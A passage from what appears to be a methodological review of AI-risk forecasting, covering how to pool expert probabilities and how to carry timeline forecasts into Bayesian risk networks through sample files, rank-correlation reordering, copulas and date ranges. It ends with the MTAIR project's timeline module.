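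Critics replied that the arithmetic mean of the same results was about 9.7%. The 1.6% came from a geometric mean of the odds, the method that Atkinson used to pool timeline forecasts. In the two-premise example, this method would give about 12.5%, while the arithmetic mean gives 25%. One reason to use it for pooling the views of equally good forecasters is that the arithmetic mean can give too much weight to a single alarmed expert. If one expert in ten is certain of catastrophe, the mean is at least 10%. But with the geometric mean, one expert who gives a probability of zero reduces the pooled answer to zero. Neither point shows that a modeller should apply the method to simulated products of different people's answers.

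Bates also conceded that many of the premises are probably correlated, and thought the important question was whether they were independent enough for the result to stand. Another objection was that the model treats every step in Carlsmith's argument as necessary for catastrophe. Allowing for some chance that they aren't all necessary could raise the estimated risk substantially.

Bates's more defensible argument is that funders should spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. In the example with four cases, a test that revealed the right case would be valuable, because a government would probably respond differently to risks of 1% and 81%. Such research can only help if the spread describes facts that someone can discover, such as how hard alignment is. If the spread only describes differences among survey respondents, some of it may come from misreadings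 of the question or careless answers.

### A spread of opinions is not a spread of dates

The timeline slider shows a second-order distribution over the probability that APS systems arrive by 2070. It is easily confused with a distribution over arrival dates, since both represent uncertainty about timelines. Suppose ten experts all put the probability of arrival by 2070 at 65%. The slider's distribution has no width, but the experts may still think that APS systems could arrive at any time from next year to the end of the century. Now suppose that five experts are certain that APS systems will arrive in 2069 and five are certain of 2071. They almost agree about the date, but the slider's distribution is as wide as it can be, with half of the answers at 100% and half at 0%.

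The two kinds of spread also behave differently in a network. A sampled date can influence other variables. For example, if a draw has AI arriving in 2029, an arrow from the arrival date to the readiness of safety methods can lower the chance that they are ready. A sampled value of 90% on the slider only means that the draw assigns a 90% probability to arrival by 2070. It doesn't indicate that AI arrives early, and nothing else in the Analytica model responds to it.

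Martin, Chrisman and Englander suggest that a user can replace the spread of opinions with its mean when making a decision. Replacing a spread of dates with one number is safe only under stricter conditions.

### When one probability is enough

Let T be the arrival date, c the cut-off, p(t) the probability that AI arrives in year t, and r(t) the chance of catastrophe if it does. The risk from arrivals up to the cut-off is

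Σ p(t) r(t) = P(T ≤ c) × r̄,

where the sum runs over all years up to c. The first factor on the right is the single probability that the modeller imports. The second, r̄, is the average risk over those years, weighted by how likely AI is to arrive in each.

Entering a single probability therefore gives the same overall risk as using the full range of arrival dates if r(t) is the same for every year before the cut-off, or if the modeller has averaged r(t) over the same dates that produced the single probability. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% may well meet the second condition. It is a fair summary of his views if he considered the full range of his own arrival dates when he chose the later numbers.

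The trouble begins when somebody updates the timeline. Suppose AI is certain to arrive by 2070, and the risk is 0.5 if it arrives early, before 2035, and 0.1 if it arrives later. An old forecast gives each period a 50% chance, so the average risk is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

A modeller enters 100% for arrival by 2070 and 0.30 for catastrophe given arrival. Then a new forecast gives early arrival a 90% chance. The risk should now be

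0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

The network still gives 0.30, which is based on the old forecast. The probability of arrival by 2070 is 100% in both the old and new forecasts, so the modeller has nothing to change in the timeline input. If forecasts get longer instead, the network overstates the risk. With a 10% chance of early arrival, the correct risk would be 0.14.

The error does not arise when an update leaves the balance between early and late arrivals before 2070 unchanged. Suppose the old forecast had instead been 40% early, 40% late and 20% after 2070. The risk from arrivals by 2070 is then 0.24, which is 80% of 0.30. If a new forecast rules out arrival after 2070 and splits the probability evenly between early and late, the modeller can raise 80% to 100% and correctly get 0.30. Forecasters rarely revise their views this way. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, such as METR's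 findings at Anthropic, mostly moves probability from later years to earlier ones.

A modeller who replaces Carlsmith's 65% with a current figure of, say, 95% and keeps his later probabilities is therefore likely to make this error. Carlsmith chose those probabilities in 2021, when he thought there was a 35% chance that APS systems would not be feasible within 49 years. If early arrival leaves less time to prepare, they are probably too low for a forecast centred on the next few years. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% after only one year, and changing the first premise alone could have raised it to at most 7.9%.

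In the example, moving the cut-off to 2035 would solve the problem, because the risk changes at that date. The network would need a probability of catastrophe for each answer, 0.5 for arrival before 2035 and 0.1 for arrival after it. Carlsmith's chain has no place for the second number, because it counts no risk when its first premise is false. With a 2035 deadline, the chain would give 0.25 under the old forecast, which is the risk from arrivals before 2035 only.

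Asking experts for one number also makes it hard to check how they averaged across scenarios. At the 2023 workshop on the Analytica model, participants said that to judge the fourth premise they had to consider several very different worlds. In some, developers had already deployed aligned APS systems as a defence, or smaller accidents had prompted a strong response. In others, AI improved too quickly for anyone to react. Participants had to estimate the chance of serious damage in each world, weight it by how likely that world was, and add the results. A reviewer who does this informally is unlikely to record the weights, so nobody can update them when the timeline changes.

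### Risk as a function of the arrival date

To correct a stale average, a modeller needs some estimate of r(t). McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, offers a simple one for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field. McAleese guessed that superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. As a formula,

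r(t) = 50% − 1% × (t − 2022).

This gives a risk of 42% for arrival in 2030, 22% for 2050 and 2% for 2070. Two forecasters who are both certain that superintelligence will arrive by 2070 could therefore disagree by 20 points about the risk, if one expects it in 2030 and the other in 2050. Because the risk falls linearly with the arrival date, each of them could calculate it from their average arrival date, but not from their probability of arrival by 2070 alone.

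The numbers are rough. McAleese chose 50% as a point between the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for this century, which assumes serious efforts to make AI safe, and a risk of perhaps 90% if nobody had done any alignment research. A fall of one percentage point a year assumes that the problem takes 50 years to solve. The risk could fall more slowly over time if researchers solve the easiest problems first, or faster because the number of researchers is growing and their work should become more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the dangerous ones.

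McAleese also considered other dangers humanity would face during a delay. Some, such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change, are what Nick Bostrom called state risks, which accumulate for as long as humanity is vulnerable to them. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese put their combined chance of causing an existential catastrophe at about 0.003% a year, some 300 times smaller than the yearly gain from alignment research. Others are step risks, which come with a particular event such as the invention of a new technology. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from engineered pandemics and other new technologies was about 8% over the century. An aligned superintelligence could prevent many of these catastrophes, so a later arrival leaves people exposed to more of them.

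McAleese argued that estimates within a factor of ten of the truth are good enough for such comparisons. This is reasonable for state risks. Even if alignment research reduced AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points a year, delay would still remove about 30 times more risk than it added. The argument is less convincing for step risks, because spreading the 8% evenly over the century gives 0.08 points a year, almost the same as 0.1. A modeller should therefore state whether the network estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe or of any existential catastrophe, since a later arrival could lower the first while leaving the second nearly unchanged.

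### A race between alignment and catastrophe

Bates's second analysis added time to Carlsmith's argument, which concerns whether every step towards catastrophe happens. Bates thought it was better to ask whether they all happen before something else removes the danger, and compared the situation to a race between a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, an unrelated catastrophe, and a solution to alignment. The first to finish determines the outcome, so the steps have durations as well as probabilities. Bates simulated the race thousands of times with durations drawn from the survey, and assumed that someone would invent AI before 2070.

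Without timing, the model gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Adding the timing race lowered the risk to 6.7%. Bates held the probability of each step at its average so that the drop would come only from timing, not from the skewed products that had driven the first analysis.

The median date for catastrophe in the survey was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked, and the median date for solving alignment was 2060. A model using only these medians would always have alignment solved three to six years after the catastrophe. But about 20% of respondents expected a solution before the catastrophe, and sampling the dates gives that possibility some weight.

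Bates's model can also estimate risk for different arrival dates. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe. McAleese's line is much steeper, falling from 48% to 2% between the same years. The steeper the slope, the less accurate an average risk becomes when the forecast behind it changes. If a forecast changes from an even split between 2024 and 2070 to a 90% chance of 2024, the risk rises by about a quarter in Bates's model, but by about three-quarters on McAleese's line. Neither slope is based on measurements of how quickly safety research reduces risk.

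There are several reasons to doubt the fall to 6.7%. Much of the probability taken from AI catastrophe moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule, so humanity's overall prospects improved by less than AI risk fell. Bates assumed that alignment is a single event that removes all risk, and acknowledged that money or expertise might limit progress more than time does. Some of the survey's questions were also ambiguous, and none asked for the chance of a catastrophe by 2070.

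The analysis may also count alignment research twice. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe presumably allow for someone solving alignment in time. Bates tried to avoid this double counting by treating the alignment step in Carlsmith's chain as the chance that alignment is trivially easy, and counting harder solutions only in the race. But if respondents did not make this distinction, the 9.8% already accounts for some of the worlds that the race then subtracts.

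Bates drew the durations at random from the survey answers. If the model draws each duration separately, it can combine one respondent's short AI timeline with another's long alignment timeline. People who expect AI soon may have systematically different views about how long alignment takes, and separate draws would lose that link. Anyone with the individual answers could use the shuffle test to measure how much this loss matters.

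### Live forecasts in AMTAIR

The MTAIR project built its networks by hand, and by one estimate each took 200 to 400 hours of expert work. Updating one meant rebuilding much of it. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) proposes a faster method called AMTAIR. A language model reads a text about AI risk and extracts the claims and the causal links between them. A second step adds probabilities to produce a Bayesian network. Meyer also wanted the networks to take in live forecasts from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

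So far, no live forecasts feed into the nodes. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* leaves full integration to future work and sets out what it would require. Software would have to match each variable to forecasting questions that rarely mean quite the same thing, give more weight to reliable forecasts, and align the timing of questions and variables. Market questions specify dates, such as "AGI by 2030", whereas risk models often estimate what happens "given AGI development". The chapter proposes to reconcile the two with careful conditioning.

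The chapter's summary of Carlsmith's argument changes the milestone and date in the first premise. Its main list gives an 80% chance of transformative AI this century, while a footnote gives the original 65% chance of APS systems by 2070. The six probabilities in the main list multiply to 6.4%, but the chapter reports Carlsmith's total of 5%. An automatic link based on the main list would search for forecasts of the wrong milestone by the wrong date.

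In the format AMTAIR uses, each node has a few possible states with one probability for each. If a node for AGI by 2070 were connected to a live forecast, it would receive a single, frequently updated number. Suppose forecasters moved their median arrival date from 2045 to 2030 and raised the chance of arrival by 2070 from 95% to 97%. The node's probability would rise by only two percentage points, and the probabilities further down the network would still reflect the old dates.

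An example file in the chapter has a similar problem. It gives human disempowerment a 20% probability, and existential catastrophe a 95% probability with disempowerment and 0.1% without it. The total probability of catastrophe should therefore be about 19%, but the file lists 5%. The file only illustrates the format, and software that recalculated the total would catch the mistake. It would not catch a stale average, because the outdated forecast is inside the conditional probabilities.

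AMTAIR handles correlation by first assuming independence, then using sensitivity analysis to find where that assumption matters, and modelling the correlation there. This saves work, but the sensitivity analysis has to vary the right quantity. Varying the probability of AGI by 2070 would show a modest effect, because most forecasts already put it near 100%. To find the larger effect, a modeller would have to vary the arrival date before 2070 and ask how each later probability should change with it.

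## Passing on samples, a fitted dependence or a table of date ranges

A risk network can respond to a shift from late to early arrival only if it receives more than one probability. The modeller can use the timeline model's own draws, a distribution rebuilt from published percentiles, or a table of date ranges. The draws preserve the most information, so the other two are mainly useful when nobody has published draws or the network's software can't read them.

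AI researchers have documented two of the methods in this section. The Full Takeoff Model samples its inputs with specified rank correlations, and AMTAIR gives each node a short list of possible states. Neither passes a whole timeline forecast to a risk network. The other methods come from other fields: a file format from oil exploration, a reordering method from the study of nuclear waste, copulas from finance and decision analysis, and an automatic way of choosing ranges from reliability engineering.

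### Passing on the draws

A file of draws has one row for each simulated future and one column for each variable. One row might contain a training requirement of 10³² operations, full automation in 2031 and a takeoff of 1.5 years. The modeller enters each row's values into the network, calculates the chance of catastrophe for that row, and averages the results over all rows.

Savage, Scholtes and Zweidler (2006), in *Probability Management, Part 2*, call such a file a SLURP, short for "stochastic library unit, with relationships preserved". They compare it to a representative sample of citizens, in which each person's income, education and family size stay together. A single column is a SIP, or stochastic information packet. According to Guesstimate's *SIPS and SLURPS*, a SIP contains a name, a note on where the data came from, and the samples.

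The method rests on an identity:

S(F(X)) = F(S(X)).

If the modeller runs the risk network on every draw of the inputs, the results are a valid set of draws of the output. The modeller can add these results to the file as a new column, which keeps each one linked to its arrival date, and pass the file on to another model, such as one that estimates economic damage.

The identity assumes that every row is equally likely, but Halstead's adjusted forecast gives some simulations more weight than others. A modeller who imports the forecast needs to either include a column of weights or pick rows at random in proportion to their weights.

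Draws also preserve relationships that a correlation coefficient misses. Savage and colleagues plot two variables that show an obvious pattern but have a correlation of only 0.075. If a network needs a value for each year, such as the share of tasks that AI can do, the file gains a third dimension for time, so each draw becomes a small table.

A risk estimate also needs enough draws. In the earlier example where AGI is either easy or hard to build, the risk in each row is either 50% or 3.1%. An average over 10,000 draws would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, while an average over 40 draws would be off by about 3.7 points. The 40 trajectories that Kwa plotted are therefore probably too few for a risk estimate, even if someone read the values off the graph.

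### How rows break

A modeller can easily separate the values in a row by accident. They might sort the takeoff column to find its median without reordering the other columns to match, or use software that samples each column separately.

Missing values cause a less obvious error. In 11% of the Full Takeoff Model's runs, full automation doesn't happen by 2100, so those runs have no takeoff duration. If the modeller deletes the blanks from the takeoff column and leaves the arrival column alone, every duration below the first blank moves up to the wrong row. At that rate, the first blank would usually come within the first twenty rows, so almost the whole file would be misaligned.

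*SIPmath Standards*, which describes a common format for these files, requires columns to have the same number of draws before anyone combines them. Equal length isn't enough, because two columns of 10,000 correct values are still independent if the arrival dates come from one simulation and the takeoffs from another with different random numbers.

Checking percentiles won't reveal any of these errors, because each column still has the right marginal distribution. The shuffle test won't reveal them either. Reordering the takeoff column would make no difference, and the modeller could mistake this for evidence that dependence doesn't matter. A column of simulation run numbers is a better safeguard, because the modeller can use it to match values before combining them.

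Analytica, the program behind the slider version of Carlsmith's argument, can import and export SIPs. Its *Stochastic Information Packets (SIPs)* explains that the draws stay aligned along a shared index called Run. The most compact format rounds each column to 256 distinct values. If these are evenly spaced, arrival dates between 2025 and 2100 would be about three and a half months apart, which is harmless. But a single draw that put arrival a thousand years from now would widen the spacing to about four years. The modeller should use the finer format, which has 65,536 values, or store very late arrivals as "not by 2100".

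### Fitting a curve to published percentiles

If forecasters publish only percentiles, the modeller has to reconstruct the marginal distributions and then the dependence between them. Savage and colleagues defend using rough distributions when precise ones aren't available. They compare this to shaking a ladder before climbing it, which people do even though shaking applies different forces from climbing.

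A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the variable follows a bell curve, fits Davidson's takeoff durations fairly well. With the published median of 2.9 years and roughly the right spread, its 10th percentile is 0.7 years and its 90th is 11.5, compared with the published 0.8 and 12.5. At the 99th percentile, it gives 35 years instead of 28. That difference would matter little in a network where long takeoffs carry almost no risk, but could matter in one where danger accumulates with every month of takeoff.

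Before joining two columns of percentiles, the modeller has to check that they cover the same runs. Davidson's takeoff percentiles cover 89% of runs, and the median arrival date among those runs is the 44.5th percentile of the full set, which is earlier than the published median of 2043.3.

### Restoring dependence by reordering

Rank correlation is the correlation between the positions of values after sorting. The earliest arrival date has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and so on. Moving the latest arrival from 2100 to 2500 doesn't change its rank, so a few extreme dates can't dominate the result.

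In *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, Iman and Conover (1980) developed a way to give independently sampled values a chosen rank correlation. Their example was a model of a nuclear waste store, in which the time until groundwater reaches the waste is correlated with the properties of the surrounding rock.

Suppose a modeller has five arrival dates and five takeoff durations (0.8, 1.5, 3, 7 and 12 years) and wants a rank correlation of 0.6 between them. The modeller gives each date a random score from 1 to 5, then adds 0.6 times the date's rank to 0.8 times its score. The modeller then matches durations to dates in order of these totals, starting with the shortest duration for the lowest total.

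| Arrival | Rank | Random score | 0.6 × rank + 0.8 × score | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 | 4 | 3.8 | 1.5 years |
| 2031 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 years |
| 2036 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 3 years |
| 2045 | 4 | 5 | 6.4 | 12 years |
| 2070 | 5 | 2 | 4.6 | 7 years |

The multiplier 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²), which gives the totals a correlation of exactly 0.6 with the ranks. After sorting, the rank correlation is 0.8 rather than 0.6, because five values allow only a few orderings. The method is much more accurate with more draws. In Iman and Conover's tests with a target of 0.75, the average result was 0.724 with 15 draws and 0.743 with 100.

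With more than two variables, the modeller puts the target correlations in a matrix C and the random scores in a table R, with a column for each variable. T is the matrix of correlations that the scores happen to have. The adjusted scores are

R* = R(PQ⁻¹)′, where PP′ = C and QQ′ = T.

P and Q are matrices with zeros above the diagonal, and the prime means transpose. This step removes the accidental correlations and adds the desired ones. The modeller then reorders each variable's values to match the ranking of its column in R*. In the nuclear waste model, which had 15 variables and 100 draws, the largest error among the 105 correlations was 0.036.

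Only the pairing of values changes, so the marginal distributions stay the same. But the target correlations have to be compatible with each other. For example, if the arrival date has a correlation of 0.9 with both the requirement and takeoff duration, the correlation between those two can't be below 0.62.

The documentation for one implementation, *cornode function*, warns that reordering a column also destroys any links it already had. Suppose arrival dates and requirements come from the same simulation but takeoffs come from elsewhere. If the modeller reorders only the arrival dates to match the takeoffs, the dates no longer match their requirements. Moving each date together with its requirement avoids this.

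A risk network needs the rank correlation between the takeoff model's outputs, such as arrival date and takeoff duration. Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model*, the repository with the model's code, lets users set rank correlations between groups of inputs, such as the "medium" correlation Davidson specified between the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap. Copying an input correlation into the network would be a mistake, because the correlation between outputs also depends on the model's equations. Davidson also thinks the input correlations were probably too high, which would make extreme outcomes too common.

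If the source model comes with a published scatter plot of the two outputs, as Davidson's does, the modeller can estimate their rank correlation from it. Otherwise, the modeller could ask the forecasters for an estimate and run the network with several values around it.

### Copulas

A copula is another way to join marginal distributions. Sklar's theorem says that any joint distribution can be written as

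F(t, d) = C(F₁(t), F₂(d)).

F(t, d) is the probability that AI arrives by date t and that takeoff lasts at most d years. F₁(t) and F₂(d) are the separate probabilities of these two events, and C is the copula. Ruppert (2011) explains in *Copulas* that the copula contains all the information about dependence, and the marginals, here F₁ and F₂, contain everything else. A modeller can therefore choose the copula and the marginals separately.

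The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from two correlated normal variables. The modeller generates a draw with correlation r in four steps.

1. Draw two independent numbers, z and e, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Calculate w = rz + √(1 − r²)e, which has a correlation of r with z.
3. Convert z and w to percentiles of the bell curve.
4. Look up the arrival date at z's percentile and the takeoff duration at w's percentile.

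For example, if r = 0.6, z = −1.28 and e = 0, then w = −0.77. Here z is at the 10th percentile and w at the 22nd, so the draw combines an early arrival with a fairly short takeoff of about 1.3 years on the lognormal curve above.

*Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) recommends this copula for risk models in which experts supply the marginals and the correlations. Its best-known weakness is that extreme values rarely occur together. With r = 0.6, takeoff has a 39% chance of being in its shortest 10% if arrival is in its earliest 10%. That chance falls to 19% when both cutoffs are 1% and to 9% when they are 0.1%, and it approaches zero as the cutoffs shrink further.

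Shah and Steinhardt's *Independence Assumptions (Part 2)* gives an example from the housing market, where analysts modelled debt payouts with a Gaussian copula. The copula captured the ordinary correlation between payouts but gave joint extremes far too low a probability.

This weakness has little effect on the average risk from AI, because the earliest 1% of arrivals can add at most one percentage point to it. It matters more when estimating the probability that AI arrives within months and takes off within weeks.

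An empirical copula copies the rank order of real draws instead of using a formula. This could be useful when forecasters publish draws once and later update only their percentiles. The modeller would keep the ranks from the old draws and take the values from the new marginals, assuming the dependence hasn't changed. *The Copula Layer of the 3.0 Standard* describes this method for the SIPmath format and shows that it can reproduce almost any pattern, including a smiling face.

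That version of the format stores a formula for each variable's percentiles instead of the draws. Its files can be several orders of magnitude smaller, but the formulas alone don't record how the variables depend on each other. A timeline forecast with 10,000 rows and five columns takes up very little space, so there is no good reason to discard the original rows.

### Hard limits

A correlation coefficient can't represent a rule that makes some combinations impossible. In Davidson's model, the effective FLOP gap can't exceed the distance from today's largest training run to AGI. The table shows two invented sets of four draws, measured in orders of magnitude.

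| Distance from today's largest run to AGI | Gap in set A | Gap in set B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 4 | 5 |

The sets have the same marginal distributions and the same correlation, 0.4. But the first row of set B is impossible, because the gap is larger than the whole distance to AGI. A modeller who knew only the marginals and the correlation could not tell which set was right.

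The outputs have a similar limit. If AI can't yet automate 20% of cognitive tasks, takeoff hasn't started, so it can't last longer than the time remaining until full automation. A Gaussian copula fitted to Davidson's percentiles would sometimes combine full automation in 2029 with a 12-year takeoff, which would mean takeoff began in 2017.

The modeller can check every draw against such rules and replace the ones that break them, but how they are replaced affects the result. In the earlier example with a distance to AGI of three or nine orders of magnitude, if the modeller discards every impossible draw entirely, the chance of the shorter distance falls from 50% to 25%, so AGI arrives later on average. If the modeller keeps the distance and redraws only the gap, the chance stays at 50%.

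Davidson redrew the other parameters but kept the training requirement. Its distribution came from Cotra, who had already adjusted it to reflect that transformative AI did not seem close. Discarding low requirements would have counted that evidence twice.

### Adding the common cause as a node

The modeller can also represent the reason why arrival date and takeoff duration move together. In this version, the network has a node for the difficulty of AGI, with one arrow to arrival date and another to takeoff duration. The joint distribution is then

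P(T, D) = Σ P(h) P(T | h) P(D | h),

where T is the arrival date, D is the takeoff duration, and the sum runs over the levels of difficulty h.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, it has an 80% chance of arriving in 5 years and a 20% chance of arriving in 25, and takeoff has an 80% chance of lasting 1 year and a 20% chance of lasting 5. If it is hard, these probabilities are reversed. Early arrival and a short takeoff then occur together with probability

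0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34.

If arrival and takeoff were independent, it would be 0.25. Their correlation is 0.36, which follows from the conditional probabilities, so nobody had to choose it. With the earlier formulas for risk, the chance of catastrophe is about 22%.

Financial analysts and oil companies use factor models, which work the same way. Savage and colleagues describe how Shell modelled its exploration projects. The amount of oil or gas in one region was independent of the amount in another, but the value of every project depended on world oil prices. Analysts could therefore model each project separately and still capture the risk that many would lose money together.

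A common-cause node is especially useful if the cause also affects other parts of the network. For example, if AGI needs little computation, more companies can afford to build it, so the modeller can add an arrow from difficulty to the number of developers. A copula between arrival and takeoff would not include this effect.

With draws from the source model, the modeller can estimate the conditional probabilities by grouping the draws by training requirement and counting the arrival dates and takeoffs in each group. If arrival and takeoff are still correlated within the groups, the training requirement isn't enough as their only common cause. This will probably happen with Davidson's draws, since slower takeoffs go with earlier AGI when the requirement is fixed. Investment could be another common cause, because Davidson assumed that if spending grows quickly in one area of AI, it will probably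 grow quickly in others. The modeller could add a node for investment, or an arrow from arrival to takeoff.

### Dividing dates into ranges

Much Bayesian network software handles only nodes with a limited number of states, so the modeller has to divide arrival dates into ranges. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 2, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5^(T/10) if it arrives in T years. The four risks are 87.1%, 70.7%, 50% and 25%, and the exact average is 58.2%.

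| Ranges | Date used for each range | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each date separate | 2, 5, 10 and 20 years | 58.2% |
| 2 and 5 together, 10, 20 | 3.5, 10 and 20 years | 58.0% |
| 2, 5, 10 and 20 together | 2, 5 and 15 years | 57.1% |
| 2 and 5 together, 10 and 20 together | 3.5 and 15 years | 56.9% |
| All together | 9.25 years | 52.7% |

Even two ranges remove most of the error from using a single date. Merging the two late dates adds more error than merging the two early ones because the late dates are ten years apart and the early ones only three, which outweighs the steeper risk curve at early dates.

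The modeller can avoid the error by using the average risk in each range instead of the risk at the average date. With two ranges, the average risks are 78.9% and 37.5%, which give exactly 58.2%. As with a single cut-off year, these averages become outdated if the forecast changes within a range, but narrower ranges make the error smaller.

Ranges can also weaken the dependence between arrival and takeoff. If a network records only that AI arrives between 2030 and 2040, it uses the same distribution of takeoff lengths for the whole decade, even if takeoffs in the source model are much shorter at the start than at the end.

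Narrower date ranges make the tables larger. If a node has k parents with m states each, the modeller needs a probability distribution for each of the mᵏ combinations of parent states. For a catastrophe node with two outcomes, each distribution is a single probability.

| States per parent | Two parents | Three parents | Four parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 625 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
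| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 160,000 |

No expert could give 1,000 careful answers, so the modeller would need a formula to fill such a table. Counting draws doesn't solve the problem either, because 10,000 draws across 1,000 combinations would average ten each, and many combinations would have none.

### Letting the software choose the ranges

Dynamic discretisation keeps tables small by using narrow ranges only where they help. *Nonuniform Dynamic Discretization in Hybrid Networks* (Kozlov and Koller) introduced the method. *Inference in hybrid Bayesian networks using dynamic discretization* (Neil, Tailor and Marquez, 2007) developed a simpler version, and *Modelling Dependable Systems using Hybrid Bayesian Networks* (Neil, Tailor and colleagues, 2007) used that version to estimate the reliability of engineered systems.

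The simpler version starts with a few wide ranges for each variable and calculates the probabilities in the network, taking any evidence into account. It then estimates how much information each range loses by treating the probability density as flat. The total loss for a variable is

D = Σ ∫ f(x) log(f(x) / gₖ) dx,

where f is the true density, gₖ is its average height in range k, and the sum adds up the losses from all the ranges. The software splits the range with the largest estimated loss in half, recalculates the network and repeats until the results settle. If new evidence rules out arrival before 2030, for instance, it can concentrate its ranges on later dates.

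The simpler version looks at each variable separately, so it can miss correlations. Langseth, Marquez and Neil tested this version in *Fast approximate inference in hybrid Bayesian networks using dynamic discretisation*, using a variable X that was equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 and a variable Y that was usually within 0.1 of X. Because X has a flat density, the software calculated no benefit from splitting its ranges further, and it failed to represent the correlation with Y. They fixed this by making the software split every variable, starting with the range that has the most probability.

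A modeller importing a timeline could run into this problem by giving arrival dates a flat distribution over a decade. Another problem could arise if the network has nodes for the start, end and duration of takeoff. Any two of these determine the third, and the basic method struggles with variables that are almost completely determined by their parents. Langseth and colleagues address this by blurring such relationships at first and sharpening them as the ranges narrow. Leaving out one of the three nodes would be simpler.

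### What to publish with the import

A reader should be able to check whether an imported forecast still matches its source. The SIPmath format and Analytica both have a place to record where data came from, but a reader can't detect a broken row or a lost correlation from a citation alone. A modeller could publish a short record like the one below, which uses the Full Takeoff Model as an example.

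| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source version | Model, date, settings and any later changes | Davidson's 2023 analysis with Cotra's training requirements |
| Draws | Number, weights and whether rows are intact | 10,000 equally weighted runs, each with its run number |
| Percentiles reproduced | Published and imported values side by side | Median full automation in 2043.3, median takeoff of 2.9 years, 11% not by 2100 |
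| Correlations reproduced | Rank correlations before and after import, and the number of impossible combinations | Arrival with takeoff, and requirement with each of them |
| What was dropped | Variables, conditions and adjustments left out | Economic growth, and Davidson's own allowance for sudden jumps and delays |

The model version needs particular care because descriptions of the same model can differ. Davidson's report describes sampling each input between a conservative and an aggressive value. In the instructions for Epoch AI's code, those values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, so one draw in ten would fall outside them. Someone could therefore rerun the code correctly and get a wider distribution than the published one. Comparing the percentiles of the two distributions would reveal the difference.

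For a fitted dependence, the record should also include the curves, the copula and the source of the correlation. For a table of date ranges, it should include the cut-off dates and the probabilities within each range, so that another modeller can recalculate the average risks when the forecast changes.

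## Rebuilding the timeline model inside the risk network

A file of draws gives a risk network the results of a forecast but not most of the reasoning. The MTAIR project tried to include the reasoning by rebuilding Cotra's method as a module of a larger network in Analytica, so that one program could calculate both when advanced AI arrives and what happens afterwards. Davidmanheim (2021) introduced a preliminary version of the network in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*.

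The module estimates when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. The project defines HLMI as machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information processing that humans do. Some surveys use the same term for machines that outperform humans at every task, which is a harder milestone.

### From hardware to an arrival date

The module first calculates how much computation the largest project could buy each year by dividing its budget by the price of computation. The price falls in line with Moore's law, the long trend towards denser chips, until some uncertain year. After that it falls at a new, uncertain rate, with a chance each year that it stops falling for good.

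The budget starts at the cost of the most expensive AI project of 2021. It grows at the recent steep rate for some years and then grows with the world economy. If companies race to build HLMI, the budget rises to a share of world output similar to what technology firms spend on research and development. A large government project would raise it to about 1% of the richest country's output, similar to the share spent on the Apollo and Manhattan projects.

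The module compares this supply with five anchors for the computation required. Four adapt Cotra's anchors, merging the three neural network anchors into one. The fifth extrapolates how the benchmark scores of deep learning systems improve with computation. The team planned to give each anchor a lognormal distribution because the true values could differ from the estimates by orders of magnitude.

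Cotra treated the evolution anchor more or less as an upper bound, while the MTAIR team wanted a best estimate of how hard it would be to evolve HLMI on a computer. They therefore divided evolution's computation by a speed-up factor, because engineers could use smaller populations, select more strongly for intelligence and cut simulated lives short. They also added the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings, and included a factor for luck in case intelligence rarely evolves even on planets like Earth.

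The anchors feed into seven routes to HLMI.

| Route | Computation required | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary algorithms | The evolution anchor | An environment that selects for intelligence |
| Deep learning with ordinary improvements | A weighted combination of all five anchors, reduced by algorithmic progress | Enough data of the right kind |
| Deep learning combined with symbolic methods | The deep learning requirement, adjusted up or down | Hand-designed symbolic software |
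| Cognitive science | The human lifetime anchor | An understanding of how the mind learns |
| Brain emulation or simulation | Depends on how finely the brain must be simulated | Brain scans, neuroscience, a simulated body, and legal and social acceptance |
| Neuromorphic AI, which borrows low-level brain processes | The human lifetime anchor | The relevant neuroscience |
| Other methods | Not modelled separately | The discovery of a new method that works |

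HLMI arrives on the earliest date when any route has everything it needs.

The project combines this "inside view" with two outside-view methods, which ignore the details of each route. One extrapolates the automation of work and progress in the subfields of AI until they reach human level. The other compares HLMI with past developments. In the project's illustration, people worked on nuclear energy, the internet and a cure for cancer for a total of 88 years and succeeded twice, a rate of about 2.3% a year. The rate should fall as the search for HLMI continues without success, so the yearly chance is

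P = 1 / (Y + m),

where Y is the number of years of unsuccessful work and m is 44, which makes success about 50% likely within the first 44 years. Counting from 1956, Y was 66 in 2022, and the chance of HLMI that year was 1/110, or 0.9%. From then on, the cumulative chance would not reach 50% until about 2130. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how much weight a user gives to the outside view.

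### Questions that affect both timing and takeoff

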